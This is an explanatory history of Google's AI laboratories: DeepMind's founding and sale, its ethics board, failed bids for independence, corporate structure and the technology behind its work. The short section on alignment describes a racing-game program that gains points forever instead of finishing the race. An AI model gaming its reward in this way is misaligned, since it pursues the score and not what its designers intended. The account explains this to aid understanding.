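# DeepMind, Google Brain and Google DeepMind: Google's AI laboratories from 2010 to 2026

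## What are DeepMind, Google Brain and Google DeepMind?

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. It is based in London, employed about 6,000 people in 2025, and develops Gemini, the family of AI models behind Google's chatbot. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in its 2025 annual report (*Form 10-K*) that all fifteen Google products with at least half a billion users use Gemini models. Google formed the laboratory in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014, with Google Brain, a research team it had started in California in 2011.

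### The laboratories and their leaders

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in November 2010. Hassabis and Legg had met at a neuroscience unit of University College London, and Hassabis was chief executive from the start until the merger. The founders wanted to build a general-purpose AI, which many people then considered far-fetched science fiction, as Hassabis (2023) recalled in *Announcing Google DeepMind*. The company's early programs learned to play Atari video games. Its best-known later programs were AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and for which Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry.

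After Google bought it, DeepMind stayed in London and ran its research separately from Google's. It called itself "Google DeepMind" for about two years, so that name on a 2015 paper refers only to the London company.

Google Brain began in 2011 inside Google X, the company's division for experimental projects. Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado of Google started it with Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor, and Dean remained its leading figure. The team worked in Mountain View, close to the people who made Google's products, and Google used its work in speech recognition on Android phones, photo search and Google Translate. In 2015 the team released TensorFlow, free software for building AI systems. Google Brain belonged to a wider division, Google Research, which still exists. Only the Brain team merged with DeepMind in 2023, as Pichai and Hassabis explained in *Google DeepMind*, their message to staff.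 The rest of Google Research continued separately under James Manyika.

Hassabis ran the merged laboratory until 5 August 2026, then became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who joined DeepMind in 2012 and started its deep-learning team, now heads the laboratory. He is a senior vice president and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, interpreted the change as formalising Hassabis's earlier move away from daily management. Pichai and Hassabis wrote in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that the chair's job is strategy and advice. Kavukcuoglu oversees the models, the research and the Gemini app. Hassabis also still runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind in 2021.

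### The technology in outline

Both laboratories built their work on neural networks, which are programs made of many simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. The weights start out more or less random. During training, a procedure compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over a very large number of examples. In 2012 Google Brain trained a network on ten million still images from YouTube videos, and parts of the network came to respond to cats although nobody had labelled the cats. Engineers do not write the rules that a trained network follows and cannot simply read them off from its weights, so they find out what it does largely by testing it.

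In reinforcement learning, DeepMind's speciality, a system acts and receives a score, called a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. For the Atari games, DeepMind's network took in the raw pixels on the screen, and the points in the game served as the reward. AlphaGo first learned from the recorded moves of human players, then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and won all 100 of its games against AlphaGo.

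A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each word or fragment that might come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the passage and predicts again. Today's language models use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. In a transformer, the calculation for each word can draw directly on every earlier word, and chips can process many words in parallel during training. Developers turn a language model into a chatbot by training it further on examples of good answers and, often, by reinforcement learning with people's ratings as the reward. Gemini therefore draws on the traditions of both laboratories.

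Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they are and how long they run. Training usually takes far more compute than a single use of the finished system. AlphaGo Zero could play on four of Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), but its training used computing worth millions of dollars. Language models have improved as developers have used more compute to train them. A laboratory therefore needs large amounts of chips and electricity to work at the front of the field, which gives whoever pays for them strong influence over it.

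Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks about as well as people. There is no agreed test for it, so researchers can disagree about how close a given model comes. Hassabis told his staff in August 2026 that he felt it was "close at hand". Three months later, Kavukcuoglu called it the laboratory's guiding ambition in a Financial Times interview, as Mathur (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. AGI has therefore remained the laboratory's goal through both the merger and the change of leader.

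Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. This can be difficult even in a racing game, where a program trained to collect points may find a way to collect them forever without finishing the race, because its designers rewarded points rather than finishing. A more capable system with access to computers, money or laboratories could do more damage if what it was trained to do differed from what its designers intended. Much of the argument over safety at Google concerns how much effort alignment research should get and who may hold back a model when its test results are bad.

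### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2010 | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind in London. |
| 2011 | Dean, Corrado and Ng start Google Brain in California. |
| 26 January 2014 | Google confirms that it is buying DeepMind. |
| September 2015 | DeepMind signs an agreement with a London hospital trust to share patient information for a medical app. |
| 2 October 2015 | Alphabet replaces Google Inc. as the listed company. |
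| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. |
| 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer. |
| 2018 | Google issues its AI Principles, which rule out some uses of its AI, weapons among them. |
| 2020 | AlphaFold predicts protein shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. |
| December 2020 | Timnit Gebru, who studied AI ethics at Google, leaves in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. |
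| November 2022 | OpenAI, a rival laboratory, releases the chatbot ChatGPT. |
| 20 April 2023 | Google merges DeepMind and Google Brain, which ends a years-long effort by DeepMind's leaders to win more autonomy. |
| December 2023 | Google releases the first Gemini models. |
| February 2025 | Google rewrites its AI Principles and drops the list of uses it had ruled out. |
| 5 August 2026 | Kavukcuoglu takes over Google DeepMind; Hassabis becomes its chair. |
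| By 30 November 2026 | Google has released four new Gemini models, named Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. |

### Who owns what

Alphabet is a holding company, and Google is by far the largest company it owns. It reports Google's results in two segments, one for products such as search, YouTube and Android and one for cloud computing. Its other companies, such as the driverless-taxi company Waymo and Isomorphic Labs, are grouped as Other Bets. Alphabet books the central research on frontier models, meaning the most capable general ones, separately under "Alphabet-level activities", on the ground that this research supports all the businesses.

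Alphabet is a listed company, meaning that any investor can buy its shares on a stock exchange, in this case Nasdaq in the US. It must publish audited accounts and warn investors of serious risks to the business, and its directors owe legal duties to the company and its shareholders. American courts give directors wide discretion to judge what serves shareholders, so a listed company may lawfully spend money on safety research or turn down a profitable contract. Its managers make these decisions under the scrutiny of investors, whose buying and selling sets a new share price every trading day. Alphabet's shares closed 4% lower on the day of the August 2026 reshuffle, according to the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah. The change of leader may explain only part of the fall, or none of it, because observers were also waiting for a delayed Gemini model.

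Super-voting shares carry more votes than ordinary ones, so their holders can control a company while owning only a small part of it. Alphabet's Class B shares have ten votes each, Class A shares have one, and Class C shares have none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own enough Class B shares to control just over half of all the votes.

Below Alphabet, the chain of ownership runs down to the company that Hassabis and his partners founded.

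| Company | Place in the chain |
|---|---|
| Alphabet Inc. | The listed parent, a Delaware corporation with its offices in Mountain View |
| Google LLC | Alphabet's largest business, and an intermediate parent of the DeepMind companies |
| DeepMind Holdings Limited | An English company that holds at least 75% of the votes in DeepMind Technologies and may appoint and remove its directors |
| DeepMind Technologies Limited | The original DeepMind company, which carries out research for the rest of the group |

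The third row comes from the *Persons with significant control* entry in Companies House's UK company register, as of April 2024. DeepMind Holdings became a person with significant control in November 2019. The layers of ownership have changed more than once. In its 2015 accounts, for example, DeepMind reported that a Google company in Ireland owned it outright. Alphabet has been at the top since it was created.

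Google DeepMind has no row of its own because Pichai set it up as a unit to organise people and projects across several countries. The old London company still exists under it but has little independence. According to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, the merger had no effect on the company's operations. The company earns its revenue by selling research to other companies in the group, and other Alphabet companies employ everyone who works there. Google LLC has promised in writing to support it financially for at least a year at a time.

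DeepMind's two directors in 2024 were Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, neither of them a founder. Yi had been a director since 24 January 2014. That day, two days before Google confirmed the purchase, Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman and the investor Jaan Tallinn all resigned as directors, according to DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014). Large groups commonly run their subsidiaries this way, and the resignations are no sign of bad faith. But they left Hassabis leading the research for the next twelve years as a manager whom Google could replace, without a seat on the board of the company he had founded.

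### The main question

The history of these laboratories is a case study in what happens to a laboratory's commitments on safety, and on the uses of its technology, once a large company owns it. Google reportedly agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought DeepMind. It later published its AI Principles, and Google DeepMind has a policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

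These commitments differ in who can undo them. A company can rewrite a policy it has published, as Google did with its principles in February 2025. A promise made to the sellers in a takeover may be formally more binding, but someone must have the standing and the will to enforce it, and the sellers usually go on to work for the buyer. Inside Alphabet, all formal authority over the laboratory runs up to Pichai, then to the board, and then to the shareholders, two of whom can together outvote the rest. Any other pressure has to come from staff, the press, courts or governments.

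Google's ownership also gave DeepMind things that safety research needs, including steady funding, a great deal of compute and, later, some of the most capable models in the world to study. Without Google, DeepMind would still have needed a backer to pay for its chips and researchers, and Facebook and Elon Musk were among those who courted it. Google's record should therefore be compared with what another rich backer would have allowed. This is a lower standard than full independence, but it is much harder to measure. Evidence about the early years is also thin because Google and DeepMind both declined to reveal who sat on the ethics board.

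## Why did DeepMind's founders sell to Google, and on what conditions?

DeepMind's founders set out to build AGI in 2010, when few investors or researchers took the goal seriously. Their theory of how to build it led to the program that caught Google's attention. They also feared what might follow if they succeeded, so they asked for unusual conditions when they sold.

### The founding idea

Hassabis presented the theory in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference about machines that might improve themselves until they far surpassed people. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article for The Economist's magazine *1843*, reconstructed the talk. Hassabis said researchers had tried two routes to AGI. Some wrote the rules for a thinking program by hand, but he thought the mind was too subtle for that. Others tried to copy the brain's physical wiring, which he compared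 to studying a computer's transistors to find out how Microsoft Excel works. He proposed borrowing the brain's general methods instead. For instance, recent studies suggested that the brain replays experiences during sleep and draws general lessons from them, and a program could do something similar.

DeepMind planned to train its programs on games. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer, knew that games suited a learning program because a game is self-contained and keeps score, and a computer can play it thousands of times faster than a person. Games also fit Legg's idea of intelligence, which he and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had defined as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By that measure, a program that learned many different games without any changes to its code would have a little general intelligence, while a computer that could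 only play chess would have almost none.

Legg had also written more about the danger than the other founders. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, he argued that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power and that people should prepare for it well in advance. In a 2011 interview on the web forum LessWrong, when DeepMind was less than a year old, he ranked AI as the greatest risk of this century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

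The founders thought that people who understood the risk were the right people to build the technology. Suleyman told Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) that he saw no contradiction in this, and that the aim was to reduce the harms without giving up the benefits. He was interviewed for *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history of the rivalry over AI based on more than 80 interviews. The weakness of the founders' position is that anyone can adopt it. If each group trusts itself more than the others, a shared fear of AGI leads to more laboratories, and in 2015 it led to one that damaged DeepMind's plans for safety.

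### The first investors

Peter Thiel, the billionaire co-founder of PayPal, funded the Singularity Summit, and Hassabis had come to San Francisco largely to meet him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who wrote about the dangers of AI, introduced them. Hassabis had prepared for a year and planned to win Thiel's attention by talking about chess. Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million of the first £2 million DeepMind raised. According to Hodson, Thiel worried most that advanced AI would arrive too slowly, because he thought the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline.

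Elon Musk invested about two years later for nearly the opposite reason. When Hassabis visited SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, Musk told him about his plan to settle Mars as a refuge from disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow the settlers there. Musk had not considered this, and he soon bought a stake in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

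Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also invested early and sat on DeepMind's board until the sale. He was concerned about safety, and in The Guardian's 2017 article *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* he argued that handing powerful AI to the highest bidder was unlikely to turn out well, giving an arms race in autonomous weapons as an example. The amounts he and Musk invested are less clear than Thiel's share.

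By the time of the sale, DeepMind had at least 50 staff and had raised more than $50 million, according to a source quoted in TheDomains' *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm Deep Mind* (2014). Hodson put the return for Thiel and the other early backers at 5,000%.

### The program that played Atari

DeepMind's best evidence for its theory was a program that taught itself to play Atari video games from the 1970s and 1980s. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published it in December 2013, combining a neural network with reinforcement learning. Hassabis called reinforcement learning "equally important" in an interview excerpted in St. Cloud State University's *The Deep Mind of Dennis Hassabis* (2015).

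The program worked as follows.

1. It took in the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to grey. A single frame would not have shown which way a ball was moving.
2. The neural network turned these pixels into one number for each possible action, such as moving left, moving right or staying still. The number, called a Q-value, was an estimate of all the points the program could expect from then on if it took that action and played well afterwards. Later points counted slightly less than immediate ones.
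3. The program usually chose the action with the highest Q-value. Now and then it chose at random, which let it discover good moves that it had rated too low.
4. It stored each experience in a memory: the frames, the action, any points scored and the frames that came next.
5. It repeatedly drew a random batch of old experiences from this memory and corrected the network on them, an artificial version of the replay that Hassabis had talked about in San Francisco.

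The correction in the last step needs a target, since nobody tells the program what the right Q-value is. The program calculates one from its own next estimate:

target = points just scored + γ × (highest Q-value in the next position)

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the network valued a move at 9. The move earned 1 point, and the best action in the next position has a value of 10. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, so training adjusts the weights to raise the estimate from 9 towards 10.9. Over millions of frames, this spreads credit for a point back to the earlier moves that made it possible.

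Mnih and his colleagues used the same network design and settings for seven games. Their program beat earlier learning programs on six of them and an expert human player on three. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a bat to knock out rows of bricks, DeepMind's agent learned by itself to send the ball behind the bricks and let it rebound there.

Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, saw a demonstration and wanted to buy. People were impressed less by how well the program played than by the fact that DeepMind had not programmed the games into it. A method that needs only a screen and a score might work on many other problems, including Google's. Hodson described two limits that a demonstration would not have shown. The program that played Breakout would have failed if someone had moved the bat slightly higher on the screen, and few real problems come with a score that goes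 up after each good decision. Google was therefore buying a promising method and the people who had invented it. Payne (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, quoted a report by the technology site Re/code that described the deal as largely a purchase of talent, led by Page himself.

### Why they sold

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he considered the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Metz and colleagues traced his change of mind to an auction in late 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Toronto, offered himself and two graduate students to the highest bidder. DeepMind took part but soon dropped out. Google won at $44 million, nearly as much as DeepMind reportedly raised in all its years as an independent company. Hassabis concluded that a small company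 could not keep its best researchers when larger ones could pay so much.

Hodson, by contrast, wrote that Hassabis did not need to sell, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by making games. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a biography based on more than thirty hours of interviews with Hassabis, is closer to the New York Times version. According to a book review on LessWrong, Mallaby found that money had become uncomfortably tight. By late 2012 Thiel would not invest more, because he thought AI had become too expensive and too fashionable. Hassabis was not keen on joining Google, but he disliked spending his time raising money, and Google could credibly promise the computing power he wanted.

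Both versions may be right. DeepMind could probably have paid its staff for some time, and a games business might have supported a modest research group. But it could hardly have paid for a race against Google, and Hassabis wanted to be first. OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown that an independent laboratory can raise enormous sums, though both had to take money from large technology companies. Mallaby told Axios, in *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), that the sale gave Hassabis a parent company with the cash his rivals still have to raise.

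Facebook was the other serious bidder. Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders more money than Google did but would not accept their conditions, according to Metz and colleagues. Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* reported that Hassabis has also said he turned down a higher offer. Hassabis told Mallaby that he also rejected Facebook because Zuckerberg did not seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk tried to buy the company too, but failed. He may have helped Google acquire it by boasting to Page about his investment in DeepMind.

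Most of the evidence that the founders gave up money for principle comes from the founders and their friends, who have an interest in telling it that way. Tallinn said that Google's promise of an ethics board was part of the reason for choosing Google, but added that he had not seen the details of the negotiations. USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), a notice from the Swiss university where Legg took his doctorate, cited analysts who had told the Financial Times that Google offered better terms. "Terms" can cover more than price, so this need not contradict the other accounts. The promise of computing power would have been a strong reason to choose Google even without an ethics board.

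### The price

Google confirmed the purchase on 26 January 2014 but would not say how much it had paid, so every figure comes from unnamed sources. Re/code reported $400 million. The same day, The Information reported more than $500 million in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014). Hodson later reported $600 million, Metz and colleagues $650 million, and The Guardian £400 million.

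Currency differences explain part of the range in reported prices. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m* (2014) converted $500 million into £302 million. At that rate £400 million is about $660 million, so the Guardian's figure and the highest dollar figure are nearly the same. Someone may also have mistakenly reported £400 million as $400 million, though there is no proof of this.

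The rest of the gap may exist because some sources counted only the money due on the day of the sale, while others included earn-outs, the payments that founders and early employees had to stay for several years to collect in full. Hodson estimated that Hassabis's stock was worth about £100 million and reported that Alphabet had pushed the founders' earn-outs back by two years.

### The conditions

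A Google spokeswoman confirmed the purchase to AFP but none of its conditions, and declined to comment further (*Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, 2014). Hassabis has since said in an interview on The Verge's podcast *Decoder* that Google agreed to let DeepMind pursue research into general AI. The conditions meant to restrain Google are harder to document.

The ethics board is the best supported of the reported conditions. Efrati broke the news on the day of the sale, citing two people familiar with the deal. Google did not announce the board, but senior people at DeepMind, by then a Google company, later confirmed that it existed. According to Metz and colleagues, the founders demanded an independent board of technologists and ethicists to oversee DeepMind's AGI technology. Tallinn called it a promise, which fits the public evidence, though the board may also have rested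 on a contract that outsiders have not seen.

The ban on military use is much less well documented. Metz and colleagues reported that the founders insisted on both the ban and the ethics board. Google did not confirm the ban at the time of the sale, and no published contract contains it, so it is safest to treat it as a promise between the people who made the deal. Google's later rules on weapons are separate.

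The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement would be the strongest of the three, if Hodson's source was right. That source, one anonymous person familiar with the transaction, told him that the two sides signed the contract in the year before the purchase and that senior London barristers had drafted it. According to the source, it gave the ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist, so that Google could not take it over alone. DeepMind refused to answer Hodson's detailed questions and neither confirmed nor denied the account, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

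Even a genuine contract of this kind would have two weaknesses. First, it would take effect only when DeepMind had AGI, and because there is no agreed test for AGI, Google could argue that DeepMind had not reached it. Until then, DeepMind's other work would be unprotected, however valuable or dangerous. Second, the contract might be hard to enforce. If the only parties were Google and the DeepMind company, Google has controlled both since the sale and could have them agree to change the terms. The founders would be in a stronger position if they had signed in their own names, because they could then go to court themselves. It is unclear from Hodson's account whether they did.

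### The ethics board

Details of only one meeting of the board have become public. It was held on 14 August 2015 at SpaceX, in a conference room just outside Musk's office, according to three people who spoke to Metz and colleagues. Musk, Page and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, attended. Musk and Page had quarrelled at a party a few weeks earlier. Page had described a future in which people merged with machines and the best form of intelligence won. Musk said that this would destroy humanity, and Page accused him of favouring his own species.

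Hassabis hoped at the time that the best AI researchers could work together in one careful project, which people compared to the Manhattan Project. Bringing powerful sceptics onto the board fitted that plan. But Musk had tried to buy DeepMind the year before and resented losing it. A few months after the meeting, he and Sam Altman founded OpenAI as a rival, and Hoffman later joined its board. According to Mallaby, Hassabis was furious because he believed Musk and Hoffman had used what they heard about DeepMind's plans against him.

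The choice of members was one cause of the failure. An overseer needs to understand the technology and care about the outcome, and in 2015 many of the people who did were rich enough to start their own laboratory. Musk's motives were partly competitive, but he also thought that Page was too relaxed about the danger. His distrust of Google made the conflict worse, because it gave him a reason to build an alternative. The other cause was the members' lack of power. When Google bought the company, Musk lost whatever influence his shares had given him, and nothing on record suggests that the people in that room could have stopped Google from doing anything.

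Five months later, in January 2016, a Guardian journalist asked Hassabis whether he would publish anything about the board. He said that DeepMind had convened it and it was "progressing very well". He called it an internal board that discussed confidential matters, and said its purpose for the moment was to educate its members about the issues. He added that nothing major had happened to justify an announcement. His description was positive even though the board's only known meeting had ended badly. He may have meant a new group with different members, but DeepMind never explained.

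The board's membership and discussions stayed secret. The Guardian asked DeepMind and Google about them several times and got one answer on the record in three years, the one from Hassabis. A spokesperson added in 2017 that DeepMind wanted independent experts from outside AI and needed time to bring them up to speed. In October of that year, Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* reported Suleyman as saying that the board dealt with the ethics of AGI, which he expected to arrive in 10 to 30 years. One of Hodson's sources told him in 2019 that all three founders were members. If so, the board was rather different from the independent one they had reportedly demanded.

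The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity, defended the silence. He told The Guardian that the board was meant for long-term questions, so it was more important to set it up well than quickly, and that he knew of no other small group that had set up such a check on its buyer. This is a fair defence of a slow start but a weaker one of secret membership, because outsiders could not tell whether the board was independent of Google or whether it met at all. DeepMind's leaders do not seem to have relied on the board, since they began talks with Google about a more independent legal structure in the same year as the SpaceX meeting.

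## Why did DeepMind fail to win independence from Alphabet?

In 2015, DeepMind's leaders began trying to gain more independence from Google, an effort DeepMind code-named Project Mario. Google initially offered much of what they wanted but withdrew the offer in late 2016. DeepMind never found a threat strong enough to make Google renew it, and Google ended the talks in April 2021.

Most of what outsiders know about the years before 2021 comes from Mallaby, who had close access to DeepMind and interviewed Hassabis at length. His account is therefore stronger on what DeepMind's leaders wanted and remember than on why Google's managers changed their minds. Parmy Olson, who reported the end of the talks for The Wall Street Journal, relied on unnamed sources. Neither company has published the documents they exchanged.

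### Google's offer and its withdrawal

In 2015 Google was reorganising under Alphabet so that businesses far from search and advertising could become separate companies alongside Google. According to Mallaby, Google offered that year to spin DeepMind out. A spin-out turns part of a company into a separate company, in which the parent may keep all, some or none of the shares. DeepMind would have had a nine-member board, known as the 3-3-3 board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents.

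On such a board a decision needs five votes, so neither DeepMind nor Alphabet could win without at least two of the independents. DeepMind's three members would have needed two outside votes to stop Alphabet from using DeepMind's technology for weapons, for instance, and the same number to refuse an ordinary product request. Whoever chose the independents and their successors would have held most of the power. Choosing outsiders had already proved hard with the ethics board, since one guest at its SpaceX meeting went on to found a rival laboratory.

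A balanced board also remains subject to the company's shareholders. In English law, those with more than half the votes can remove a director at any time, whatever the director's contract says, unless the company's rules give some shares extra votes on that question. If DeepMind had stayed an English company and Alphabet had kept most of the shares, the 3-3-3 board would have needed protection of this kind. Without it, Alphabet could have replaced directors who disagreed with it.

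By the summer of 2016 the two sides had a term sheet, an outline of the main points of a deal written before the full contract. Term sheets are usually not binding, except for clauses on matters such as confidentiality. DeepMind was then at the height of its fame because AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol in March.

In November 2016 David Drummond, Alphabet's chief legal officer, and Pichai reversed the company's position on whether DeepMind could leave. Pichai was then chief executive of Google but not yet of Alphabet, so the person responsible for Google's products helped make the decision. Early in 2017 Pichai proposed splitting DeepMind in two instead.

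Google could reasonably consider splitting DeepMind so that it could manage the staff working on its products and data centres differently from those doing research that might not make money for decades. But the applied projects drew on the research, and the founders' influence depended on keeping their researchers together. However DeepMind was divided, Google would have found it easier to absorb two smaller groups one at a time.

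### Plan B

DeepMind's leaders also prepared a way to leave Google that did not depend on its goodwill. Under Plan B, according to Mallaby, they would raise $5 billion from outsiders and turn DeepMind into a company limited by guarantee. Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion. The founders wanted to create what they called a "global interest company", which would serve the world at large instead of shareholders. English law has no such category, so its legal form would be a company limited by guarantee.

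An ordinary company is limited by shares. Investors buy shares, which give them votes and a claim on the profits, and they can sell them. A company limited by guarantee has no shares. It has members, each of whom promises to pay a small fixed sum, often £1, if the company fails. The members elect the directors and can change the company's rules, which normally require it to spend any surplus on its stated purpose. Many British charities and clubs take this form, as does the London School of Economics. Such a company can still sell services, borrow money and pay high salaries.

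Becoming a company limited by guarantee would have changed DeepMind's position far more than the 3-3-3 board. Under Google's offer, Alphabet would have kept three seats and could also have kept shares. In a guarantee company, Alphabet would have had no seat unless the rules gave it one, and no rival could have bought control, because such a company has no shares. The members, who might have been the founders, outside experts or both, would have answered to nobody, so the public would have depended on the judgement of a small group that chose its own successors. Members can also usually change the rules with three-quarters of the votes, so later members could have abandoned the original purpose.

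This legal form made it harder to raise money because outside investors could not have received shares in the company itself. Their money would have had to be a gift, a loan or a payment for something such as a licence, unless DeepMind set up a subsidiary for them to own. Hoffman's pledge covered a fifth of the target, so DeepMind still had to raise $4 billion on the same terms. Hoffman was also an awkward ally after the SpaceX meeting, and in 2017 he joined the board of Microsoft, one of Google's main competitors.

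Five billion dollars would not have funded DeepMind for long. The company lost £282 million in 2017, according to Hodson, and £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019. At the 2019 rate, $5 billion would have covered its losses for seven and a half years, but the losses had been growing by about 30% a year, and at that pace the money would have run out in the fifth year. An independent DeepMind might also have lost some of the income it received from Alphabet's companies for its services, which would have made its losses larger.

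The hardest problem was that the new company would have started without DeepMind's code, patents or staff contracts, because Alphabet owned these along with DeepMind itself. Plan B therefore needed either Alphabet's consent to a transfer or a mass resignation followed by years of rebuilding.

Events at OpenAI later tested whether a laboratory's legal form can protect its purpose. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing, and he was back within days. The board had real legal powers, but it could not use them against the staff and the main backer together. DeepMind's founders would have had more loyalty from their staff than OpenAI's board did, since the researchers had come to work for Hassabis, but the founders would have been just as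 dependent on whoever supplied the chips.

### Suleyman's part

Suleyman was the founder who spoke most in public about oversight, and he could also have helped DeepMind leave, since it would have needed someone to persuade hundreds of researchers to give up Google's salaries. Olson told the podcast Keen On America in 2024 that Suleyman was known inside DeepMind as a "Pied Piper", and that people he interviewed could feel within 20 minutes that they had to join.

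Suleyman's record on outside oversight was mixed. He had set up a panel of independent reviewers for DeepMind's health work, but one resigned because he thought the panel was mostly for show. People familiar with the dispute told Hodson that Suleyman had scoffed at the idea of giving members the powers of company directors. DeepMind said it did not recall this, and the panel's chair defended its independence. If Hodson's sources are right, Suleyman refused his own reviewers the kind of power that DeepMind wanted independents to have over Google.

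Suleyman was no longer at DeepMind when the talks ended. After staff accused him of bullying, DeepMind hired an outside lawyer to investigate and removed him from management in 2019. Google then made him a vice president, and Olson called its welcome of him a moral failing. DeepMind had lost one of the main advocates of independence, though the best chance of a deal had already passed in 2016.

Suleyman and Hoffman later tried something close to the plan with Inflection AI, which they helped to found in 2022 with a duty to the public written into its charter. It raised about $1.5 billion, more than Hoffman had pledged to DeepMind, but the money did not keep it independent for long. In 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of his staff. The comparison is imperfect, because Inflection was building a chatbot in a crowded market and DeepMind would have started with a much stronger scientific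 record.

### The end of the talks

In early 2018 Alphabet's board received a written paper on whether DeepMind should become independent. Directors need a business reason to give up something valuable, and that case would have been difficult to make because Alphabet had paid hundreds of millions of dollars for DeepMind and had covered its losses since. The directors could have agreed if they thought DeepMind would work better or keep its researchers longer outside the group, and they could have kept a licence to its inventions. The board did not let DeepMind go, and the talks continued for another three years.

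Other events in those years pointed away from independence. In November 2018 Google took over DeepMind's health division, with little warning to its hospital partners. In March 2019 Google announced a council of outside experts to advise it on AI, and closed it nine days later. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, wrote in a note added to *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) that the council could not function as Google had wanted "in the current environment". Mallaby cites the episode as evidence against relying on outside boards. It does show how quickly a dispute over members can end one, but the council could only give advice, so its collapse is weak evidence of how a board with votes and legal duties would behave.

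Hassabis told his staff on a video call in late April 2021 that the effort was over. The Wall Street Journal reported this on 21 May, and Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) carried an extract. The founders had argued that a single company should not control AI as powerful as they were trying to build, and had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spin-out as another option. This would have left Alphabet with a stake, so by the end DeepMind's leaders were willing to consider much less than the full separation in Plan B.

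Google refused on financial grounds, telling DeepMind that a nonprofit structure made no sense after Google had spent so much on the laboratory, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021). DeepMind did not confirm that it had lost such a bid. A spokesperson said it had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group" and still had operational autonomy. The statement does not mention any plan to leave the group, so it neither confirms nor denies Plan B.

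Hassabis also told staff on the call that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Olson identified it as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review body. The council improved on the 2014 ethics board in one respect, because it could examine DeepMind's current work, while the earlier board was meant for AGI. But Google's managers would be judging decisions in which Google had a commercial interest, and DeepMind had no guaranteed share of the votes. On a 3-3-3 board, Alphabet's people would have been a minority.

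It is unclear what happened to the earlier ethics board or to the contract that Hodson described. Olson has said that the board Google promised "never actually happened". The SpaceX meeting did take place, but she is probably right in the sense that no independent board ever had legal control over DeepMind's technology.

### Who held which bargaining chip

DeepMind's leaders had leverage, though most of it would work only as long as nobody tested it. Hodson thought in 2019 that Hassabis could use this leverage to shape the laboratory's future.

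| Bargaining chip | Who held it | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Alphabet | Using it bluntly could drive researchers away. |
| Employment contracts | Alphabet, through DeepMind | Researchers could resign, and rivals wanted them. |
| The founders' remaining payments from the sale | Alphabet, which reportedly delayed them by two years | Hassabis cared about money mainly as a means to do his research. |
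| Code, patents and other intellectual property | Alphabet, through DeepMind | Researchers kept their knowledge, and DeepMind had published many of its methods. |
| Computing power and cash | Alphabet | Outside backers could replace some of it. |
| Loyalty of the researchers | Hassabis | Many might have stayed if leaving meant lower pay or less computing power. |
| Public reputation | DeepMind | It needed new successes, and Google paid for them. |

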